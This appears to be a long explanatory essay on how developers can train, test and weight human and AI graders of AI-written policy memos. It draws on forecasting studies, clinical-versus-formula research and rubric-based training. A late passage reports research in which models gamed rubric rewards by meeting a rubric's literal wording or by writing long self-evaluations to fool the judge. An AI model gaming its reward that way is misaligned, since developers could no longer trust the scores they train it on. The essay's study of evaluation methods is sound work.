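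In the 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos also report what 237 academics, officials and others expected before they saw this result. The table gives the median forecast for three groups.

| Forecasters | Expected effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 5.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 |
| Staff of nudge units | 1.95 |
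| Actual average | 1.4 |

The staff did best here, but they were far off on nudges in academic journals, expecting an average of 3.3 points when the actual figure was 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group generalised from the trials it usually saw. Academics mostly read published trials, while staff of a nudge unit also see the failures. The researchers estimate that a trial with no statistically significant result had only about a 10% chance of publication. The literature is therefore a wicked environment, because most failures are missing from it.

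An economist from a nudge unit who knows the average effect of nudges would be right to doubt a memo that promised a ten-point gain from a reminder letter. But a grader who compares two proposals also needs to know which will have the larger effect, and there is weaker evidence that experts can predict this. Each forecaster saw details of three nudges from a set of 14. Their median forecasts rose somewhat with the actual effects, but the relation could be due to chance, and it was about the same for experienced and inexperienced people. Fourteen nudges are too few to show that nobody can rank them.

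Simple rules do surprisingly well compared with human forecasters. A forecast of no effect would have missed the nudges' average effect by 1.4 points, whereas the median forecast of all 237 people, 4 points, missed it by 2.6. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) draws the conclusion in its title from this comparison and similar ones for several other experiments.

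DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found a similar pattern across 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated effects, although their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Effects that take years to appear are harder still to predict. Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had followed their participants for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than members of the public, and on the main measure the forecasters beat the academics, partly because they were better calibrated. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. The researchers found no evidence that it helped to give some forecasters advice on good forecasting,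 details of the programme or information about the place where it ran. Most of what a grader learns from a careful policy memo is information of this kind. Seven trials are a small sample, though, and someone with years of scored practice might do better.

AI systems can now forecast some policy effects quite well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models the plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), which makes outcomes as different as income and school attendance comparable. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Half of the forecasts from a rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers were within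 0.082 SD. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

So effects like the one in step 4 are at least partly predictable, and a human grader's poor record does not prove that the cues are missing. But the trials in Vivalt's sample came with detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the description was longer. A one-sentence claim about a bonus gives both people and models much less information.

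### The missing comparison group

All of these forecasts had an answer because someone had run a trial. Most policies start everywhere at once, and then even a perfectly measured outcome does not show what the policy did. For each teacher, the effect of the bonus is

$$Y(1) - Y(0)$$

where $Y(1)$ is what happens with the bonus and $Y(0)$ is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same teacher at the same time. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) explains that statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

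Suppose a ministry introduces a bonus for new teachers, and the share who leave within five years falls from 30% to 28%. To measure the bonus's effect, the ministry would need to know what share would have left without it, and that number is not in the records.

| Share who would have left without the bonus | Effect of the bonus on departures |
|---|---|
| 35%, because other employers raised their pay | Cut them by a fifth |
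| 28%, because rents fell | None |
| 25%, because a recession made other jobs scarce | Raised them by 12% |

In every row the ministry sees the same fall of two points and would probably announce a modest success. If the top row is true, a grader who marked step 4 positive was exactly right but may conclude that the claim was too optimistic. If the bottom row is true, the same grader was badly wrong but will find the result mildly encouraging. More years of such results will not correct either mistake.

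The ministry could estimate the missing number by offering the bonus to some new teachers, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%, it would need about 860 teachers in each group, by the same calculation that gave 770 cases earlier. That is feasible for a ministry with 12,000 teachers in their first five years. It would need more teachers if it assigned the bonus to whole districts, because teachers in the same district have rents and schools in common.

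The grader would then have waited five years to learn one thing about one bonus. The ministry can learn a lot about this policy from the 1,720 teachers, but together they are only one case for someone learning to judge policies in general.

Even a good trial may not show what a ten-year national scheme would do. A bonus could keep teachers in the chosen districts by drawing them away from others, which would look like success in the trial but leave the national shortage unchanged. Other employers might also respond by raising their pay after a few years, which would shrink the bonus's effect. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) adds that it is harder to extend a result to a later time than to another group of people, because the conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect can change after the data end.

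Economists can avoid some of the wait with a method Bernard describes in a talk. They measure a policy's effect on early outcomes, then use other data on how those outcomes relate to later ones to estimate the long-term effect. A ministry could measure how many teachers stay for a second year and estimate from past records how many of them will stay for ten. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* checked this method against nine long-running trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low with every version tested. The method also assumes that early and late outcomes keep the same relation, which the bonus could change, because teachers who stay a second year for the money may leave as soon as the payments end.

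### Grading the teacher memo

Policy experience first becomes useful at step 4. Many economists can judge whether a study supports its claim, but one who has worked in a unit that records every trial, including the failures, has also had the chance to learn how large such effects usually are. That knowledge is enough to question a cut of a fifth if most pay schemes achieve much less. An economist who knows only the published studies is likely to overestimate the usual effect.

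Step 1 is harder for the same expert to grade. Records can show how many teachers leave and how many posts are empty, so the expert can catch a diagnosis that contradicts the figures. But the expert could only have learned whether it is better to start with retention or recruitment by seeing ministries try both under similar conditions, and few people have seen that even once.

Nobody has had much chance to learn to grade step 5, because few long schemes have a comparison group. An expert's label could still include useful objections, such as that the ministry can't stop the payments early or that the memo leaves out the option of a smaller scheme.

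A developer can get more from the expert by asking the AI system to add forecasts that can be checked within a year. The memo might predict that 90% of eligible teachers will claim the bonus in its first year, or that parliament will approve the money by the spring. The Canadian analysts did well on similar forecasts, and the expert would soon learn whether these were right. If few teachers claim the bonus, the ministry has a good reason to reconsider it, but even if nearly all of them do, the ministry still won't know how many would have stayed anyway.

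## Training graders on cases with known outcomes

The ministry will wait ten years to learn whether the bonus was wise, but a developer can have graders practise on other cases whose results are known or will be soon. For cases whose results will never be known, graders can compare their judgments with those of a better judge or try to predict what other skilled judges will say. These methods help graders assess the ministry's memo only if the skill they gain from practice carries over to it.

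### Old cases with the outcome hidden

A developer could collect finished trials of pay schemes and similar policies. For each trial, the grader reads a memo based only on what people knew beforehand, labels the memo's steps, and writes down the chance that the policy had the effect claimed in the memo. The grader then sees the result.

Predicting a case's outcome before seeing it guards against outcome bias and gives the grader a guess to correct. It might also have helped the students who seemed to do worse after studying labelled examples of AI reasoning, but nobody tested that.

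A grader who spends 15 minutes on each old case could work through the 770 cases from the earlier example in about five weeks, instead of waiting more than 38 years. But people still can't get as much practice as a machine. Reading the 6,000 pairs of research methods that a language model learned from would take a person more than five months of full-time work, even at nine minutes per pair.

Graders can seem more skilled than they are if they remember how some cases turned out. A grader who remembers the results of 30% of the cases and is right about 60% of the others will score 72%. A developer can choose obscure trials, change the names and ask whether the grader recognises the case before revealing the result. A grader who has never heard of a trial may still know that a recession began a year later. Hiding the date and country would prevent this, but would also hide useful cues such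 as local rents.

Graders should practise on memos like the ones they will grade, so an AI system should write them. But a current model may have read the trial's results in its training data. It could then favour the policies that worked, perhaps only through its tone, as the model in the loan experiment did. Graders would learn to rely on a signal that is missing from memos about the future. To check for this, a developer could give some graders the researchers' original trial plans instead of the AI's memos. If graders are much more accurate with the memos, the memos probably contain hindsight.

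The cases also have to come from a register that lists every trial, because most failed trials aren't published. The cases with the longest follow-up are the oldest. A scheme with ten-year results started more than ten years ago, when teachers' pay and their other job options may have been quite different.

### Questions that close within months

Much of the evidence on short-term practice comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that included the "superforecasters" mentioned earlier. Between 2011 and 2015, it competed with four other university teams in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Each year its volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes how they received accuracy scores and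 a place on a leaderboard as each question closed.

The project used the Brier score, which rewards people for giving their honest opinion. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, they can expect a score of

$$0.7 \times (0.7 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

where lower is better. If they exaggerate to 90% or retreat to 50%, they can expect 0.25. The project used the original form of the score, which adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as high as these. It also scored the forecast in force on each day a question was open and averaged the results, so someone who found the right answer only on the last day got little credit.

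Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that forecasters given less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years. The project chose at random who received the training, which taught them to look for similar past cases, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. The gain is worthwhile for so little training, though a 10% improvement only lowers a score of 0.20 to 0.18.

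The forecasters were also unusually well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports overconfidence of 3% among them and 1% among those who had both training and a team.

The untrained forecasters also saw their scores, so this experiment tested the course, not the feedback. There is less evidence that practice with feedback improved people's forecasting. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters with experience from an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In three of the four years, people who made more forecasts per question did better, but they may have been more motivated from the start, and people who update often can use later news.

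Short-term questions are at least useful for finding good forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and describes their skill as surprisingly consistent over two years. A developer might therefore gain more by using such questions to choose graders than to train them.

### Judging people on their reasoning or their results

The project's fourth-year experiment, in which some forecasters wrote longer rationales without becoming more accurate, essentially tested process and outcome supervision on people. After 90 minutes of training, the organisers told one randomly chosen group of forecasters that only their accuracy would count, a second that only the quality of their reasoning would count, and a third that both would count equally. The experiment lasted ten months and involved 1,850 people.

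Half of the reasoning score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings by other forecasters. About 11 of them rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied the training. The organisers also recorded how often an explanation led one of these readers to change their forecast.

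| What counted | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The people judged on their reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations, but as a group they made the least accurate forecasts. When an explanation persuaded readers to change their own forecasts, the change was an improvement 85% of the time, but changes prompted by this group's explanations helped no more than changes prompted by anyone else's.

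Among individual forecasters, the difference was much smaller and was clear on only one of two measures of accuracy. Individuals judged on results were about as accurate as the others at first but did better on later questions, perhaps because they felt free to drop advice that wasn't working.

Everyone learned the outcomes of the questions, but people judged only on reasoning did not see their accuracy scores until the season ended, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the scores from the effect of the incentive. A better way of scoring reasoning might also have closed the gap, though this one had more evidence behind it than most grading guidelines do.

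The forecasters made predictions rather than graded other people's, but the experiment still suggests that a developer should score graders on results where they exist, and not on how closely they follow the guidelines. This may not work for highly random or politically charged tasks, and ten-year education policy may well be both. In the studies in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments on such tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

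### Giving more weight to better judges

A developer can also give some graders more influence than others. Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the 1980s, and experts have since used it on questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. The organisers mix the questions they care about with test questions from the experts' own field. People have already measured the answers to these test questions or soon will, whereas the answer to a gold question in open-ended work is often another person's opinion.

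For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. One test question asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but the middle estimates of 48 experts averaged 533.

Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about once in ten questions. An expert who misses five is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many less than twice in 1,000 such tests. An expert's weight in the group's answer is the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score, and experts with poor scores can get no weight.

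*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 such studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. When the researchers calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest, the weighted answers scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted answers.

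The researchers also checked whether the experts differed in skill or only in luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they differed only in luck, a real panel should look like a shuffled one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected from luck alone.

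The weights can be unstable when there are few test questions. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When the researchers recalculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions, seven experts each had all the weight with some sets and none with others. The checks also show only that skill on some test questions predicts skill on others, not that an expert who knows about last year's ice also knows about the ice in 2100.

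### Practice against a stronger judge

Since programs such as AlphaGo overtook human Go players, players have been able to check their moves with software that evaluates them far better than they can. A professional may make a hundred or more moves in a game, and the final result doesn't show which were mistakes. A strong program can estimate the chance of winning before and after each move, so the player gets feedback on every move within seconds.

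Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They found that players' decisions may have improved after superhuman Go programs appeared, and that the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. The comparison was historical and had no control group. The researchers also used a superhuman program to judge the moves, so some of the improvement could be players learning to agree with programs. That possibility matters little in Go, because the programs' moves are known to win games.

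Graders could practise in this way wherever an AI system has a similar record. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of policy trials were usually close to the results, so a grader could estimate the effect in step 4 and then compare the estimate with the model's. For step 5, no person or system has a record that shows it to be the better judge. A grader who learns from a model similar to the one they grade may also pick up blind spots that the two models share, and so become less useful as a check.

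### Predicting what other judges will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that nobody can ever settle, such as what a policy would have done if the government had adopted it. The method divides people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If you expect the others to research the question properly, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate of the truth.

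That reasoning fails if people expect the others to be lazy. Everyone could answer zero, or copy the first number they find in a search, and still collect the prize. Someone who knows an important fact that the others don't know does best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest reducing these risks by using large teams that share information, keeping membership anonymous, and choosing forecasters who care about their reputations.

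They tested the method with 1,284 people online, who forecast ten things that would be known within a month, such as temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a prize for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, which used the middle estimates, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

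So trying to match good judges can motivate people about as well as trying to be right. The experiment did not test whether people learn from doing this, because the participants made their forecasts in a single survey.

In August 2020 the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to predict how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate of deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. Two independent teams of good forecasters can therefore agree closely on how to rank policies even when their combined forecast of the epidemic is badly wrong.

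*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) extends the idea to explanations by having forecasters predict how insightful other judges will find them. This is close to what a grader does with a reasoning step. The feedback still measures agreement with colleagues, though better ones. If those colleagues favour long explanations, as readers in the forecasting study did, the method rewards graders for doing the same.

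### From months to decades

The most direct evidence on whether skill lasts over longer periods comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 once the 25 years had passed.

| | Specialists' average error | Others' average error | Rise in error for each extra ten years |
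|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.02 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.05 |

Part of that rise comes from the questions. After five years, the correct answer was "yes" for only one of the 42 nuclear questions, but after 25 years it was "yes" for five. Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.12 at 25. The nuclear specialists clearly did better than that strategy at 10 and 25 years.

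Accuracy fell faster on borders, the topic where specialists had no advantage even in the short term. If this pattern is general, a short-term test can rule a grader out, since someone who shows no skill on one-year questions about teachers probably has none on ten-year questions either. Passing is weaker evidence of long-term skill, because the long-term question may depend on things the short-term one did not. Two topics are too few to settle this, and there were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997.

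In a newer project, begun with much the same hope, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions in 2022 about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Listening only to the most accurate short-term forecasters would therefore not have pointed to a particular long-term view. Their skill may still carry over to long-term questions, but this can't be checked yet because nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

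A good record is also less useful when a field changes quickly. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. It then happened. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

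Some skills do carry over because they are arithmetic. If 7% of new teachers leave each year, the share who leave within five years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^5 \approx 30\%$$

and within ten years it is about 52%. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up, and a grader can learn the correction in minutes. But the formula assumes that the yearly rate stays the same, and whether it will is the hard part of a ten-year forecast.

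Older long-range forecasts can't fill the gap. Open Philanthropy points out that even a precise forecast can be hard to check, because the quantity it predicts may no longer be measured reliably when the forecast falls due. A ministry that wants to learn from step 5 should therefore decide now which figures it will use to judge the outcome, and keep collecting them.

### A scheme for graders of policy memos

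The following scheme is for claims like the one in step 4. Nobody has tested it, and the numbers are a starting point.

| Stage | Cases | What the grader records | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching (one day) | None | Nothing | The usual effects of each kind of policy, with failures included |
| Practice | 300 finished trials | Step labels, a probability, the main reason for it, and whether they recognise the trial | The result after each case, and a summary after every 50 |
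| Test | 200 other trials | The same | Results only at the end |
| Regular work | 60 forecasts a year on current memos | A probability for an event that will be known within 12 months | A score as each answer arrives |

In both the practice and the test, the grader estimates the chance that each policy did better than the median policy of its kind. Half of them did, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The developer replaces any trial that the grader recognised.

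A grader would count as fit with an average Brier score below 0.23 on the test. Suppose a grader always answers either 30% or 70% and is on the right side of 50% for a share $q$ of the cases. Their score is

$$0.09\,q + 0.49\,(1-q) = 0.49 - 0.4\,q$$

so they need to be right on at least 131 of the 200. Someone whose true rate is 70% would pass about 93% of the time, and someone whose true rate is 60% would pass about 6% of the time. A person who guesses would almost never pass.

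At 15 minutes a case, practice and testing take 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. Finding 500 suitable trials is harder, since the two US nudge units described earlier had run only 126 between them. Several claims from one trial don't count as separate cases, because whatever affected one result probably affected the others. The developer could combine trials in education, health and employment, but would then learn little about a grader's skill in any one field. With only 50 test cases in education, a grader whose true rate is 60% would pass nearly one time in four.

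The 60 yearly forecasts, on events such as how many teachers claim the bonus, are enough to show if a grader's judgment has become no better than guessing, but too few to show a small decline. The developer also needs to check the graders on each new version of the AI system, because training may have changed what its good and bad steps look like. Twenty graders could each judge ten of the new system's memos about finished trials, which gives 200 cases in an afternoon. If the group's accuracy has dropped, the graders need more practice on the new memos before the developer uses their labels.

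Few people may pass, since experts in earlier studies had little success at ranking policies by their effects. In that case, the developer should base the labels for step 4 on the table of usual effects or on a forecasting model with a better record. Graders who pass have shown that they can judge the effects of policies over the few years that most trials last. The developer should still mark their step 5 labels separately in the data, so that it can give those labels less weight or leave them out of training.

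## Rubrics, averaging and AI graders

When a developer labels step 4 from a table of usual effects, a rule replaces the grader's judgment. Psychologists have compared experts with rules since the 1950s, mostly on questions about patients, and the experts have rarely done better than the rules.

### When a formula beats an expert

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in which people and a formula predicted the same thing, such as a throat infection, a suicide attempt or a student's grades. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

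Kahneman and Klein don't take these results as proof that experts are incompetent. They know of no study in this tradition where experts overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. Formulas do better when cues are weak, because statistics can detect a cue that a person would miss, and a formula applies it the same way every time. In lending, for example, few borrowers default, so it is hard to tell who will, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers' impressions. Formulas also do better when the right answer is almost certain and people fail only because their attention lapses. Step 3 of the memo on teachers is such a case, so a developer should leave the multiplication to a calculator.

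A formula also requires someone to know which variables to include, measure the outcome reliably, collect a body of similar cases and expect conditions to stay much the same. Finished trials can meet these requirements for some claims like step 4. Step 5 has no measured outcome and hardly any similar cases, so nobody can fit a formula for it.

### Imitating the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to get some of the benefit of a formula without using any outcomes. 29 clinical psychologists had used personality test scores to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' diagnoses only afterwards, to check whether the psychologists or these formulas had been more accurate.

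| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula based on known diagnoses | 0.44 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

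The lens model equation shows why a formula that imitates a psychologist can be more accurate than the psychologist. The typical psychologist had a consistency of 0.77, compared with 1 for a formula, and this inconsistency lowered the psychologist's correlation by about 0.07. Psychologists also picked up some useful patterns that a weighted sum leaves out, but these raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

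A reward model imitates its graders in a similar way, though it is far more complex than a weighted sum. Fatigue doesn't affect its scores, so it can be more accurate than the people who trained it. But it also learns their shared mistakes. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges have the same misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. If every grader overrates long explanations, the reward model will consistently overrate them too.

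The gain from imitation was also small. The typical model closed 0.03 of the 0.16 gap between the typical psychologist and the formula based on diagnoses, so basing a formula on outcomes helped much more than making judgments consistent.

Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best judge without knowing the outcomes, but found no reliable one. A psychologist's consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. This is another reason to be careful about removing graders who often disagree with their colleagues.

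### What averaging removes

The average of all 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical model, because their individual errors partly cancelled out. Averaging can't cancel an error that everyone makes. Suppose graders score a step out of 100. Each grader's score varies by $\sigma$ points for reasons of their own, and all of them share a bias of $b$ points. The typical error of the average of $n$ graders (the square root of the mean squared error) is

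$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With individual noise of 20 points and a shared bias of 10, this gives:

| Graders | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 13.4 |
| 25 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 10.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few graders. Going from 25 graders to 100 costs four times as much and lowers the error by only 0.6 points. Halving the bias would lower the error with 25 graders to 6.4 points.

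A bias that applies equally to every step does no harm when a developer only needs to know which step is better. If graders give every step ten points too many, the ranking stays the same. Bias is harmful when it raises the scores of some steps more than others, and averaging can then make the final choice worse.

Suppose a short memo is truly 5 points better than a long one, but graders overrate the long one by 10 points. With the same individual noise as before on each memo, a single grader scores the long memo higher 57% of the time. The long memo has the higher average score 81% of the time with 25 graders and 96% of the time with 100. Averaging over more graders reduces the noise but not the bias, so the group becomes more likely to choose the wrong memo.

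Cooke's method of giving more weight to experts with good records can reduce a bias that only some graders have, but it needs test questions with known answers.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

People are often better at noticing features of a case than at combining them. *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined tissue samples from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each sample, and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but when Einhorn put the recorded features into a regression, it predicted survival.

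A rubric uses the same strength. The grader scores each criterion on a list separately, and a rule combines the scores. Einhorn's study used the patients' survival times to determine how much weight to give each feature. A developer without outcome data has to choose the weights some other way.

The exact weights may matter less than expected. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even a sum with random weights can predict better than real judges, as long as each cue is counted in the right direction. A developer could therefore weight every criterion equally and still do fairly well. But someone has to know that each criterion goes with better results, and the list has to include the features that matter.

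Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a language model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, another AI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as "essential" or "important". An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with the criteria. In one version of the method, the reward was

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

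where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1 and important ones 0.7.

An invented rubric for the memo on teachers might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares departures with recruitment before choosing one | 1 | No |
| Calculates the cost correctly | 1 | Yes |
| Cites a study with a comparison group | 0.7 | Yes |
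| Says when the ministry could end the scheme early | 0.7 | No |

The memo scores 1.7 out of 3.4, or 0.5. If the AI system adds the sentence "The ministry should review the scheme after three years", the score rises to about 0.71. The rubric gives the same credit whether the added sentence could save the ministry seven years of wasted spending or might never be acted on.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several versions of their method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table shows how well models did after training with different kinds of reward. In the last three rows, the AI judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

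| What the AI judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by an AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by an AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Judges graded much better with any rubric than unaided, and a reference answer alone gave most of that gain. In the main experiments, an overall score from a judge who had read the rubric did better than the weighted sum. Einhorn found the opposite, but his weights came from survival times, while the researchers set these by hand.

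The study also found that one general rubric for all questions worked poorly because it missed what mattered in each case. But criteria written for each question are harder to test against results. With 20,000 questions and at least 7 criteria for each, a developer would have at least 140,000 criteria, most of which would apply to a single case. To learn whether they work, someone would have to sort them into a few common types, such as "considers an alternative", and check each type against results over many cases.

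### Do the criteria predict results?

HealthBench measures whether an answer contains what physicians think it should, not whether patients recover. Gunjal and colleagues have some evidence closer to an outcome, because their method also improved performance on difficult multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% compared with training on a judge's overall impression. These questions have known answers, so the improvement can't just be a better match with the judge's preferences, but the evidence only covers subjects where such answers exist.

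In mathematics, rubrics can supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise false reasoning in solutions that happen to reach the right answer. Graders can check such criteria by following rules.

Research plans are a harder test for rubrics. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) acknowledges that the ideal way to evaluate a plan is to carry it out and see the results, but it instead uses a language model to score the share of rubric items that the plan meets. Only the grader sees the rubric, which makes checking a plan easier than writing one. The paper argues that the scores can be imperfect as long as better plans tend to score higher. Dawes's result lends this some support, but whether better plans do score higher is still uncertain. In the study where researchers spent 100 hours on each idea,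 experts' scores for the ideas before the work had almost no relation to the scores afterwards.

Much professional work has the same gap. Patel and colleagues collected business school questions that come with rubrics based on instructors' solutions. The two leading models earned 88.4% and 87.2% of the available credit, though each met every criterion on only about half the questions. The rubrics record what an instructor expected, and even when a case concerns a real company, the score doesn't depend on what happened to the company.

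*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal, tax and journalistic work. The model's training rewards accurate citations and faithful use of sources, which a grader can check by opening the source. The developers also adjusted their automated tests to match human judgments as closely as possible, which is another example of agreement feedback.

In educational testing, criterion validity means that scores correlate with some external measure. *Autorubric* (2026) distinguishes this from reliability, since a rubric can give the same wrong score every time. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents adapt to individual users, notes that researchers usually validate automated grading by checking whether it agrees with people or whether judges agree with each other. It reports a rarer check, which compares rubric scores with task success. Models that succeeded more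 often also had higher rubric scores. The researchers could make this comparison because they could measure success immediately.

Choosing criteria that graders can agree on may also leave out others that matter. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded 24 AI essays and 6 student essays. The AI essays scored higher on formal features and organisation, and had the higher total. The student essays had the highest or joint-highest average on creativity and natural phrasing, where the graders agreed least. Such a small sample is weak evidence of who writes better, but it illustrates how a total can depend on the choice of criteria. Dropping the criteria with poor agreement would make the rubric more reliable, but it would also increase the AI essays' lead.

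Training a model against a rubric can make even a good criterion a less reliable sign of quality, as it can with any other cue. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which models learned to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. Some developers now leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't make a criterion predict good results if it never did.

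### AI help for human graders

An AI assistant can help a grader by finding the page of the ministry's records that settles step 2, or by listing studies of similar bonuses for step 4. The grader still has to read the evidence. But if the assistant gives its own verdict, the grader may accept it without checking the evidence.

Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency called automation bias. A number can influence people even when nobody offers it as a recommendation. In one kind of experiment, one group says whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, another group answers the same question about $30,000, and both then estimate the average price. The two groups' estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the starting numbers, and people confidently deny that the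 starting number affected them. A grader who sees an AI's score of 85 before reading the memo could be affected in the same way.

Over-reliance removes the main benefit of having two judges. Suppose an AI judges about 80% of steps correctly and a grader about 70%, each step is either good or bad, and their errors are independent.

| | Grader judges alone first | Grader accepts the AI's verdict nine times in ten |
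|---|---|---|
| Steps on which they agree | 62% | 96% |
| Share of those verdicts that are right | 90% | 81% |
| Share of the AI's mistakes that the grader catches | 70% | 7% |

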